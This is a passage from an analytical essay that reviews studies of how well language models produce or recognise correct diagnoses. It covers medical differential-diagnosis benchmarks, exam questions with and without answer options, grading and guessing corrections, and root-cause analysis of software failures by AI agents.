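The last row of the table comes from a subset of 26 patients whose referral letters did not mention the diagnosis. CaBot named it for 8 of them. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 38 of the other 46 patients, or 82.6%. (The network had also confirmed a diagnosis for 26 patients and suggested one for 46, but that is a different division of the same 72. CaBot named the disease for 13 of the 26 and 33 of the 46.)

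The gap of about 52 percentage points is what one would expect if the hard part were coming up with the name, because CaBot can skip that step when the name is already in the letter.

But the two groups also contain different patients. Doctors usually mention a disease because something about the patient suggested it, so those letters probably held better evidence, such as a genetic test with a suspicious result. The answer key may also widen the gap, because for most patients the "correct" diagnosis was the network's own hypothesis after reading the medical records. If a doctor had suggested a disease in the letter, CaBot and the network's reviewers could both have taken it from there, and they would then agree whether or not the doctor was right. The result of 8 out of 26 also comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 50%.

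A better test would keep the patients the same. Researchers could delete the disease's name from the letters that mention it, leave the findings in place and run CaBot again. They could also suggest a wrong diagnosis in some letters to see how often CaBot adopts it.

When CaBot listed the correct diagnosis, it usually ranked it first. It did so in 6 of 8 cases among the 26 letters without the name, and in 12 of 13 among the 26 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. If CaBot had given the right disease a modest probability for nearly every patient, that disease might have appeared lower on the list more often. The rankings are therefore slight evidence that CaBot did not omit diagnoses simply because it rated them as unlikely, but there was only one differential per patient and the lists had no fixed length.

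A low prior normally justifies leaving a rare disease off a short list. In these letters, though, the patients' doctors have already looked for the common explanations, so some rare disease is quite likely. Each particular rare disease can still be improbable, so even an excellent diagnostician limited to ten diagnoses would miss many of them. Omitting one is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than omitting scurvy for a man who lives on toast and tea.

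### What a failure rate above 80% measures

News outlets reported a much worse figure in April 2026. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models and found failure rates on differential diagnosis that often exceeded 80%. The press release, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, also reported that the final diagnosis was correct more than 90% of the time. Becker's Hospital Review, for example, ran the headline *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*. The study did not measure how often a model's list included the right diagnosis, although a reader would naturally take the headline to mean 20% of the time.

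Rao and colleagues used 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first received the patient's symptoms, history and physical examination and answered a question about the differential diagnosis. It then received more information in stages, even if it had failed at the differential, and answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The earlier conversation stayed in its input throughout. The researchers ran every case three times per model, which gave 16,254 responses, and medical students marked them against the manual's answer key. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. All ran without web search and, where there was a setting for it, without extended reasoning.

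In Merck Manuals' *Dyspnea and Back Pain in a 24-yr-old Man*, the reader has to decide "which of the following differential diagnoses cannot be excluded" and may select several options. Rao and colleagues presented the questions exactly as the manual does, so the models apparently chose from a supplied list of candidates. That is closer to rating a series of named diagnoses than to listing diagnoses unprompted.

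The marking was also strict, since a response passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. According to an article on Peter Attia MD, a physician's website, the models' accuracy on the differential questions was around 75% when partial credit counted. The same answers can produce both that accuracy and a failure rate above 80%. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right with probability 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18, so it fails 82% of such questions. Real errors are not independent and the number of options varies, so this calculation is only an illustration.

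The popular contrast between 80% failure and 90% success also appears to mix two marking rules, with the failure rate taken from strict marking and the success rate from partial credit. Under strict marking, the failure rate was below 40% on final diagnosis and over 80% on the differential, according to the article on Peter Attia MD. With partial credit, accuracy was about 85% to 95% on final diagnosis and treatment, and about 75% on the differential. Models did worse on the differential under either rule. In Rao and colleagues' regression, which allowed for differences between cases, final-diagnosis questions scored about 21 percentage points higher than differential questions.

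A third set of numbers, from 64% to 78%, is easy to mistake for accuracy. These are scores on PrIME-LLM, a measure that Rao and colleagues introduced to reward balanced performance. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and calculate what share of the full chart the resulting shape covers. With accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the chart, this works out as

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

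A model with accuracy *a* in every area gets a PrIME-LLM score of *a*². Raw accuracy across all the questions ranged from 81% to 90%, which gives 66% and 81% when squared. Most of the drop from accuracy to PrIME-LLM score therefore comes from the score's geometry, and would occur even if models were no weaker at differential diagnosis than in other areas.

None of these figures measures how often a model would leave the true diagnosis off a list it wrote itself. A model could select the true diagnosis in all 29 cases and still fail nearly every differential question by missing one alternative or including one incorrect option. Rao and colleagues believe that models settle on a single answer too early, which would make them select too few options. But in an interview with Medical Economics (*Can AI think like a physician?*, 2026), the study's corresponding author, Marc Succi, also worried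 about time lost on possibilities that should not have been listed. The overall failure rate combines the two errors, so separate counts of correct options left out and incorrect options included would be needed to show which was more common.

Test results arrive between the two questions, so a model's later success may come from better evidence rather than from recognizing a diagnosis it had omitted. The study does support the narrower conclusion that models are worse at judging which diagnoses remain possible early in a case than at choosing one when the results are in. The same is probably true of doctors, but Rao and colleagues did not design the study to compare them with models.

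Models seem to have improved at differential diagnosis, judging by partial-credit scores, although Succi also told Medical Economics that they had barely improved in three years. Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, gave an early version of ChatGPT 36 cases from the same manual and awarded a point for every correct decision. It scored 60.3% on the differential questions, about 15 percentage points below the later models, though the two sets of cases are not identical.

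### Thinking of the disease and asking for the test

All the tests described so far give the model the evidence. Doctors have to decide what to look for, and a model that asks for too little may never see the finding that points to the right disease. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, using 20 complex cases, mostly of blood cancer, written by a haematologist. The model starts with a brief description and can request one piece of information per turn before it commits to a working diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. It does this in three rounds, which cover the patient's first visit, care on a hospital ward, and detailed molecular testing.

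The best of 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. On average, models earned 66.6% of the credit for working diagnoses but 43.6% for alternatives, and every model scored lowest on alternatives. Some of this gap may come from the marking, since experts disagree more about which alternatives belong on a list than about the main diagnosis.

In one case, a 78-year-old man with leukaemia arrived with fever, a cough, worsening fatigue, breathlessness and a poor appetite. Kimi K2 Thinking immediately answered that he had septic shock from pneumonia. It offered no differential and requested no information, although its instructions made clear that the cases concerned blood diseases. A blood count, which the model's reasoning had listed among routine tests for sepsis, would have revealed immature leukaemia cells and a severe shortage of normal ones. Braitsch and colleagues classify this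 error as *premature closure*, which means accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately.

They give the same label to a quite different mistake by GPT-OSS 20B. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with "double-hit" lymphoma, an aggressive cancer in which two particular genes have been rearranged. In the final round, the model's reasoning included this possibility, the more intensive treatment it would require and FISH, the test that detects it. But the model never requested the test. Because it had no FISH result, it assumed that she had the ordinary form of the disease and recommended standard chemotherapy, which is inadequate for double-hit lymphoma.

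Neither final answer included the right diagnosis. Kimi K2 Thinking showed no sign of considering leukaemia, while GPT-OSS 20B had mentioned double-hit lymphoma but did not follow it up. A user could have helped Kimi K2 Thinking by asking what else might explain the man's fatigue, whereas GPT-OSS 20B needed a prompt to order the test it had already named.

The leukaemia case also shows a limit of named ratings. If a tester had asked Kimi K2 Thinking about leukaemia before the blood count, a modest rating would have been reasonable, because fatigue and a poor appetite are weak evidence for it. Leaving leukaemia off the list would then look like sound judgement, even though the model lacked better evidence only because it hadn't asked for any. A tester can avoid this problem by supplying the blood count in a separate conversation and asking there for both a list and a rating.

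In a third case, Claude Opus 4.6 seems instead to have considered the right diagnosis unlikely from the start. A 70-year-old man had a dark brown lump on his ankle, a sign that his lymphoma had returned. The model mentioned lymphoma in the skin as a possibility and noted that the colour was unusual for Kaposi sarcoma, a different cancer, but still chose Kaposi sarcoma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking also settled on Kaposi sarcoma, so a second opinion from another model might only have repeated the mistake.

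Braitsch and colleagues conclude that failure to seek information limits these models more than lack of medical knowledge does. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Those that obtained more tended to score higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. This is some evidence for the conclusion, but stronger models may both ask better questions and make better use of the answers. Giving every model the complete file and measuring how much its score rises would separate these two abilities.

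The study also does not give a rate of premature closure that applies elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator, found reasoning errors of any kind in 8.8% of the traces it examined, but the scheme did not count incorrect diagnoses or incomplete testing as errors in themselves.

Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right in the third round. This count understates recovery because the third round required a precise molecular subtype, so a model could identify the right disease and still get only partial credit. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. Recovery also varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initially wrong or partly wrong diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

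## The same medical cases with the diagnosis supplied

No published study of medical cases appears to have directly tested whether models recognize correct diagnoses they had omitted. To do so, researchers would collect the cases in which a model's own list lacked the correct diagnosis, then ask the model in a new conversation to rate that diagnosis and an incorrect one for comparison. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from experiments that ask a model the same question with and without answer choices.

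A few studies come close to the direct test. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes giving models a list of candidate diagnoses, adding the true one if it is missing, and recording the model's score for each. But the original list comes from the dataset, so the scores do not show how a model rates diagnoses that it has omitted. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), an AI agent assigned probabilities to a set of named diseases, and to "none of these", for 546 hospital admissions. From the patient's history alone, it gave the true disease an average probability of 0.68. That is high, but the agent might have listed most of those diseases unprompted. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tracks whether a model switches to a diagnosis that a clinician asserts, not how the model rates that diagnosis.

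The largest contrast comes from the survey of abduction by Salimi and colleagues, who tested models on DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients. The strongest model put the correct diagnosis in its top three for 98.7% of patients when it ranked supplied candidates. When models had to come up with the diagnoses themselves, the figure was 63.0%. Short candidate lists make the top three easier to reach, though, since a random ranking of five candidates would put the correct one there 60% of the time.

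### Exam questions without their options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without four answer options. The questions came from MedQA (1,273, from US licensing exams), MedMCQA (1,000, drawn from Indian entrance exams), and MedBullets (303, from a question bank for trainee doctors). Without options, the models wrote their own answers, which Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the answer key. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without, and every model did significantly worse without them.

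| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| **Qwen 3.7 Plus** | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 |
| **Qwen 3.5 9B** | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| **MedGemma 27B** | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| **MedGemma 4B** | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| **Mean of all twelve** | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

(Nananukul and Kejriwal calculated the drops before rounding.)

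Many of these questions are not about diagnosis. MedQA and MedBullets also ask how to manage a patient, and each MedMCQA question tests a single fact. The mean drop was about 36 points on MedMCQA and between 28 and 29 on the other two sets.

Some questions also stop making sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a lower baby molar, which could have many correct answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding questions that ask for an exception or depend on a missing image, and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) limits its open-ended questions to those answerable from their text alone. But Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question, so the drop they report overstates how hard it is to produce an answer.

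For MedQA, the overstatement may be small. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to rephrase 1,272 MedQA questions so they could be answered without options. Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies tested, lost 29.8 points without options on the rephrased questions and 32.4 on the originals. Across seven older models, the drops ranged from 6.6 to 29.8 points. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, but it had also rephrased the questions and judged the answers.

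### Checking for memorised questions

These exams are public, so the models may have seen the questions in training. To look for signs of this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

The drop in accuracy was smaller on the questions that models could reconstruct. On those, average accuracy fell from 88.4% with options to 62.9% without, or 25.5 points. On the rest, it fell from 81.0% to 48.4%, or 32.6 points. If memorised questions had caused the drop, it should have been concentrated among the questions that models could reconstruct.

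It is doubtful that reconstruction measures memory. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it judged that a model could infer 107 of them from the options and textbook knowledge, and it found no distinctive detail of the original question in any of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave models the first half of a question and asked for the second. Naming the dataset did not change how closely the models' text matched the original. Models may still have learned from discussions of the same cases, but there was little sign that they had memorised the wording.

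### Cases that all ask for a diagnosis

The ROUNDS experiments by Fang and colleagues are closer to the subject, because all 1,035 cases ask for a diagnosis. The model receives each case in pieces over several turns, with the question after the last piece. It either chooses from a list of options or names a single disease without one, and the findings and their order are the same in both conditions. The average score fell about 20 points, from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without, and the drop varied a good deal by source.

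| Source of cases | Cases | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MedMCQA** | 174 | 85.7% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| **MedQA** | 600 | 73.7% | 55.8% | 17.9 |
| **MedBullets** | 62 | 63.1% | 39.3% | 23.8 |
| **Dermatology, written by specialists** | 99 | 86.9% | 62.2% | 24.7 |
| **Dermatology, from public teaching material** | 100 | 79.7% | 44.3% | 35.4 |

Accuracy fell most in dermatology, where Qwen3-4B scored 79.0% on the public cases with answer options and 25.0% without them. GPT-5-mini got every specialist-written case right with options but only 84.8% without, so a model with a perfect multiple-choice score may still be unable to produce some of the diagnoses itself.

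MedMCQA had the largest drop in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study but the smallest in ROUNDS. The two studies used different models and grading, and Fang and colleagues included only diagnosis questions. This suggests that much of the 31-point drop comes from other kinds of questions.

Both studies asked for one answer, so neither measured whether models would omit the correct diagnosis from a differential diagnosis. A model that ranked scurvy second in a case of scurvy would be marked wrong in both, although it would include scurvy in a list. In the lists that Hirosawa and colleagues analysed, GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 54.6% of cases and included it among ten in 86.7%. Those were different cases, but the 32-point gap is as large as the whole drop that Nananukul and Kejriwal found. Models would therefore probably have included some of the answers they missed without options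 if they had been asked for a list.

### Medical training and room to reason

Because the two MedGemma models had the largest drops, Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on answer options than general models do. But when Bayarri-Planas and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 alongside Aloe, a version of it with further medical training, Aloe lost less at both sizes. The smaller Aloe model lost 11.7 points and the smaller Llama model 29.8, while the larger ones lost 14.7 and 19.3. This is a better comparison because the two models in each pair share the same starting point.

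MedGemma 27B's result was also quite different in ROUNDS, where it lost only about 15 points. The four medical models in ROUNDS lost about 17 points on average, and the three general models lost about 23.

One possible reason is how much the models could write before answering. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test without options, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question, including the question itself, which left little room for reasoning. Qwen 3.7 Plus used about 1,950. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest drop, used about 5,700 tokens per question with options and 530 without. The prompts may have differed in length too, but a gap that wide suggests the model reasoned much less without options.

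ROUNDS, by contrast, let models explain briefly before answering when they had no options, but required a fixed format with no explanation when they did. On MedQA questions, MedGemma 27B's score fell from 75.3% with options to 64.2% without them in ROUNDS, and from 92.0% to 56.1% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. The two studies used different samples of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that differences in room to reason narrowed the drop in ROUNDS and widened it in the other study. A cleaner experiment would give the model the same room to reason with and without options.

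### Correcting for guessing

A model with no idea of the answer still has a one in four chance of picking it from four options. If *k* is the share of questions it knows and *m* the number of options, and it guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy will be

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*,

which rearranges to

*k* = (*mp* − 1)/(*m* − 1).

For Nananukul and Kejriwal's average of 82.3% with four options, correcting for guessing gives (4 × 0.823 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.764. The models would know the answer to 76.4% of the questions and guess another 5.9% correctly. They produced the correct answer to 50.9% without options, so guessing leaves roughly 25 points of the drop unexplained.

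ROUNDS mixes four-option and five-option cases. Corrected for guessing, its average of 76.9% would fall to 69.2% if every case had four options and to 71.1% if every case had five, so a gap of 12 to 14 points remains.

The correction assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses at random, but partial knowledge is common. Suppose the options for the bruised man were scurvy, haemophilia, immune thrombocytopenia (a shortage of platelets caused by the immune system) and vitamin K deficiency. His normal platelet count makes immune thrombocytopenia unlikely, and his normal clotting times make haemophilia and vitamin K deficiency unlikely. A model could therefore pick scurvy by elimination, without connecting it to his diet.

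Elimination could account for the whole remainder. If models still get the 50.9% of questions they can answer unaided right when they see the options, they need to get 64% of the others right to reach 82.3% (0.509 + 0.491 × 0.64 ≈ 0.823). A model could do this without recognising the right answer to any of those other questions if it always ruled out two of the three wrong options, ruled out the third as well in 28% of cases, and guessed between the last two in the other 72% (0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64).

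A list of options also rules out any answer missing from it. When models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study answered without seeing the options, 3,892 of their answers matched the correct option word for word, about a quarter of all their correct answers, and 482 matched a wrong option. If exact matches were also a quarter of the wrong answers that named a listed option, only about 2,000 of the roughly 15,000 wrong answers named one. Seeing the options would have ruled out the rest. For example, a model that favoured leukaemia for the bruised man would have to abandon it if it wasn't listed, even with no new reason to believe in scurvy.

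A high probability for a diagnosis on a supplied list can be weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* explains that some of its models' probabilities must add up to one across the supplied options. The least implausible wrong answer can therefore get a high probability when the true diagnosis is missing. A named rating avoids this if the model rates one diagnosis at a time and can rate every candidate low.

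Recognition probably accounts for some of the remainder, because *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models recognise facts among options even when they fail to recall them. But how much recognition contributes in diagnosis is unknown. Researchers could find out by adding a "none of the above" option and removing the correct diagnosis from half the lists of options. A model that relies on elimination should then choose a wrong diagnosis more often than one that recognises the right answer.

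Fang and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model recognizes the correct diagnosis when it is named beside a wrong one. In a control for their experiments on misleading advice, they named both diagnoses after GPT-5-mini had answered. Its final accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 72.9% when they made no suggestion. That 10-point gain is not evidence of recognition, because the model would have gained about 14 points if it had kept its correct answers and chosen at random between the two names in all other cases.

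### How the grader changes the gap

Multiple-choice answers can be graded by checking a letter, but grading open answers requires deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing. How this is decided can change the result by more than the effect under study. Fang and colleagues scored the open answers in ROUNDS by text matching alone and again with GPT-5-mini judging the unclear cases. GPT-5-mini's own accuracy was 50.0% by text matching and 75.9% with the judge. Average accuracy across the seven models was 35.0% by text matching, 42 points below the multiple-choice score, and 57.0% with the judge, 20 points below it.

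The lower score clearly understates accuracy, and the higher one may overstate it somewhat. The judge added 22 points to the average, but the physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted. About 7 of the 22 points could therefore be invalid, which would put accuracy without options nearer 50%. Most of the disputed matches were related conditions or more specific forms of the reference answer, so whether they count depends on how exact a diagnosis has to be.

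Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge looks more dependable. A veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning reviewed 50 of its verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. But even a judge that compared answers with the key perfectly would mark down reasonable answers missing from the key. Options also show how specific an answer should be. If the options include "breaks in double-stranded DNA", a model will not answer "DNA damage". Without the options, it might give that vaguer answer, and its score would depend on whether the grader accepted it. Some of the lost points therefore reflect uncertainty about what the examiner wanted.

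### Scoring a diagnosis without asking about it

Conditional perplexity measures how predictable a diagnosis is after the case description, with lower values meaning more predictable. It can be calculated without giving the model a list of possible diagnoses or asking it about the diagnosis. If a name has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, its perplexity is 1/√(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 4.5, which is about as much uncertainty as choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at each step.

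Hirosawa and colleagues scored the final diagnosis in each of their 392 case reports, as well as the 11,698 candidates on the models' lists. The final diagnoses had a median perplexity of 39.9, compared with 133.3 for wrong candidates. A randomly chosen correct candidate has a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Within a single list, the correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than every wrong one in about a quarter of cases, compared with the tenth expected if ten candidates were ordered randomly. Perplexity therefore gives some information about which diagnosis is correct, but far too little to select it.

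GPT-4's lists lacked the correct diagnosis in 52 cases, Bard's in 123 and LLaMA2's in 178. Hirosawa and colleagues scored the final diagnosis in all of these cases, but reported the results only in combination with those for diagnoses that the models had listed. The overall median for GPT-4 would stay low even if all 52 omitted diagnoses had scored badly, so we can learn almost nothing about them from it. The comparisons within lists cover only the lists that contained the correct diagnosis.

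Researchers could answer part of the question with the same data by checking how each missing diagnosis scored against the ten candidates on the list. If the missing diagnosis usually scored better than most of them, the case description pointed towards it and the model still failed to list it. Worse scores would suggest that the description gave little indication of the answer.

Even this analysis would provide little evidence of what GPT-4 had considered, since the scores came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model that wrote none of the lists. The people who wrote the case reports already knew the diagnosis, and their choice of details may have hinted at it. Familiar names are also easier to predict, whatever the patient has. Hirosawa and colleagues adjusted for the length of each name, how common its words were among the candidates and whether they appeared in the case description, and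 lower perplexity was still associated with correct diagnoses. They did not score the names after the wrong patient's description, a control they recommend for future work. If "scurvy" were just as predictable after a description of somebody with a broken wrist, the bruises and the diet would not explain its low perplexity.

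## Missed root causes in debugging and system failures

A model investigating a software failure often works as an *agent*, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to run next. This lets it collect new evidence, unlike a model that has only a written description of a patient with scurvy. The explanations the agent lists therefore depend on which evidence it looked for, as well as how it interpreted that evidence.

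### A slow checkout page

In an invented example, an online shop is built from microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. One afternoon its checkout page takes twelve seconds to load instead of one. The checkout service is waiting for the payment service, which is waiting for a fraud check, which is waiting for a database of past orders. The database is slow because somebody moved its nightly backup to the afternoon, and the backup is keeping the disk busy. The engineer on call sees alerts from checkout and payment and asks an agent for three ranked hypotheses.

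| Rank | Component | Fault | Route to the checkout page |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Payment service | Too little processing power | Payment → checkout |
| **2** | Checkout service | Memory leak | Checkout itself |
| **3** | Network between the two | Lost data | Network → checkout |
| **Not listed** | Order database | Backup keeping the disk busy | Database → fraud check → payment → checkout |

All three hypotheses fit the two alerts, but none is the root cause. A list can also be partly right. If the agent had written "order database, memory leak", it would have named the right component but the wrong fault, and a grader would have to decide whether that counted as an omission.

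### Ranked lists from 48,000 runs

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to diagnose simulated failures. They ran 48,000 scenarios, built from 300 faults in two demonstration systems. The models received alerts drawn from logs (messages that programs write), metrics (measurements such as processor use) and traces (records of which service called which). From these alerts, the models had to give three hypotheses, each with a component, a type of fault and a route from the fault to the symptoms.

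The models were run in three workflows. In the straight-shot workflow, a model received all the alerts and a map of the system, and answered in one pass. In the ReAct workflow, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up. In the plan-and-execute workflow, it wrote a plan first and then revised it as it worked. DeepSeek-R1 was run only in the straight-shot workflow because it could not call tools.

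Qwen 3 32B produced the best lists, which included both the correct component and the correct fault for 36% of faults in MicroSS, the smaller system, and 9% in Online Boutique. Random guessing achieved 6% and 0.4%.

In the straight-shot runs on MicroSS, Qwen 3 32B's second and third hypotheses were little better than random guesses. Its first hypothesis named the right component for 36% of faults, and including the other two raised that to 52%, a gain of 16 points. Two random picks from the nine other possible locations would have added about 14 points (0.64 × 2/9). Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often gave a second and third hypothesis only because the task required them. A list of three can therefore look like a broad search when the model has seriously considered only one possibility.

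Letting models look things up did not reliably help either. Qwen 3 32B's score on MicroSS fell from 36% to 35% with ReAct and to 30% with plan-and-execute, and the smallest models often failed to finish a plan. Removing the traces often improved the answers, apparently because models given traces followed the calls between services and ignored other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

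Riddell and colleagues also drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures, and GPT-5 checked 3,073 runs for them.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| **General reasoning** | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming unsupported causal links; relying on too little evidence; anchoring on one hypothesis; making invalid inferences; contradicting oneself |
| **Knowledge of system failures** | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence specific to it; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
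| **Procedure** | Keeping a belief after contrary evidence; treating imagined results as real; speculating at length; stalling or repeating steps; making arithmetic errors |

Of these failures, anchoring, stalling, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a belief after contrary evidence were the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Runs with any one of them were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be correct than runs without it. This doesn't prove that the failures caused the errors, since a hard incident could make a model both stall and answer wrongly. But anchoring would explain why the second and third hypotheses were so weak. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses real sessions with developers, attributes 41% of wrong diagnoses to a similar problem, acting too quickly on a plausible interpretation.

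(Oddly, blaming the component that shows the symptom went with *more* correct answers. Riddell and colleagues put this down to their scoring, which credited a run for any correct hypothesis and marked it down for any flawed one.)

### Evidence that agents never collect

An agent that does not suspect the order database has no reason to check the database's disk, so it keeps collecting evidence that implicates the payment service. Given that evidence, a low rating for the right cause may be reasonable, as it may have been for Kimi K2 Thinking, which never requested the blood count.

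*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can find bugs by using a piece of software. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of runs reached the feature that contained the bug, but only 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour and 43.8% the root cause. The biggest drop came from agents that reached the feature but never performed the action that triggers the bug. In a question-and-answer program, for example, Grok 4.6 accepted and reverted answers but never opened a question through its short link, which would have triggered the bug.

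In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 investigations to see where searches for root causes go wrong. They ran nine agent programs on 500 microservice faults with Qwen3.5-Plus, and reran one of the nine with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They mapped each fault's path from its source to the visible symptom to see whether an agent was searching in the right area.

With Qwen3.5-Plus, the agents named the correct source service for 42.6% to 79.6% of faults. ThinkDepth.ai, the one program run with both models, scored 79.2% with Qwen3.5-Plus and 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task was easier than Riddell and colleagues' because the agents only had to name the service, but the results suggest that Riddell and colleagues' figures understate what newer models can do.

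ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen3.5-Plus took more rounds on average when it was wrong (50.7) than when it was right (43.1). In one failed run, an agent reached the faulty service but did not read its metrics, then went back to the symptom and blamed the affected service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed up at least some of the relevant evidence from the previous round 54.3% of the time, while Qwen3.5-Plus did so 24.9% of the time.

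Lu and colleagues sorted the errors in 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs into three families. The table shows how each family could appear in the invented incident and gives the share of failed runs that had one common error from that family.

| Family | In the checkout incident | A common form | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Omitted evidence** | The agent never checks the database's disk | Not testing a claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
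| **Misread evidence** | The agent takes a gap in the disk's metrics as a sign of health | Misinterpreting data, so that cause and effect can swap places | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| **General reasoning** | The agent still blames payment after finding its processor idle | Keeping an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

An agent that never checks the disk may not have thought of it as a possible cause, or may have thought of it and judged it improbable. An agent that checks the disk but misreads the result gives the disk a low probability because of that mistake, not because of a low prior. Lu and colleagues did not name the correct cause to the agents that had missed it, so their study cannot show how many would have recognised it.

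DiagGuard is a system used to test whether agents could find more causes with some general guidance. It has two parts. The Grounder shows the agent what kinds of data are available before its first query. The Verifier prompts the agent to audit its approach at the start and to reconcile its answer with the evidence at the end. Neither part reveals the cause.

Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both came from a set of only 57 incidents, where 3.5 points means two more correct answers. The agent mABC improved the most, from 2 correct answers to 22. On a larger set of 400 incidents, ThinkDepth.ai gained 6.5 points with one model and 9.0 with another.

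One of those 400 incidents closely resembles the slow checkout page. A slow disk on a storage machine was delaying services elsewhere, but the agent attributed the delays to an advertising service that always produced many alerts. With DiagGuard, it then examined the storage machines and found the disk. The guidance worked much like a category cue, and the model evidently had the concept of a disk fault. But the agent had also collected new evidence by then, so it is unknown whether it would have rated the disk highly on its original evidence.

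With the model Doubao, ThinkDepth.ai was right in 43.5% of single runs on the 400 incidents, but it was right at least once in five runs for 62.3% of the incidents. DiagGuard raised the five-run figure to 73.0%, so it also found some causes that all five ordinary runs missed. DiagGuard used about 80% more tokens, but the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain, because the Verifier without the Grounder used even more and gained less than half as much.

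### Supplying the file or the cause

In several experiments, researchers give an agent part of the answer and count how many more bugs it fixes. This is a more demanding measure than a named rating, because the agent has to use the information. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct file, the correct function or class, a description of the cause, or the last two together.

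| Tasks | No hint | File | Function or class | Cause | Function or class, and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified (500)** | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| **The same, with location clues removed** | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| **SWE-bench Multimodal (480)** | 33.3% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| **SWE-bench Pro (221)** | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

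On the original SWE-bench Verified tasks, the fullest hint removed about a quarter of the failures (6.6 of 26.6 percentage points). When location clues were removed from the bug reports, it removed about 40% of the failures. Hints therefore help more when the report contains less information, but most failures remained even when the agent had been given the cause and location of the bug. On SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes several files, the fullest hint helped the agent solve only six more tasks.

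The agents in *SWEeper-Bench* did much better once they knew the cause of a bug. They identified the cause in 43.8% of runs and passed the main test in 41.0%. But they had found those causes themselves, and the bugs an agent can diagnose unaided are probably also the ones it can easily fix.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote Shi and colleagues' cause descriptions after seeing the correct fix. It had instructions not to reveal the fix, but some descriptions may still have hinted at it. More importantly, Shi and colleagues did not test equally detailed descriptions of wrong causes, so some of the gain could come from having any extra explanation. They also ran each task only once per condition.

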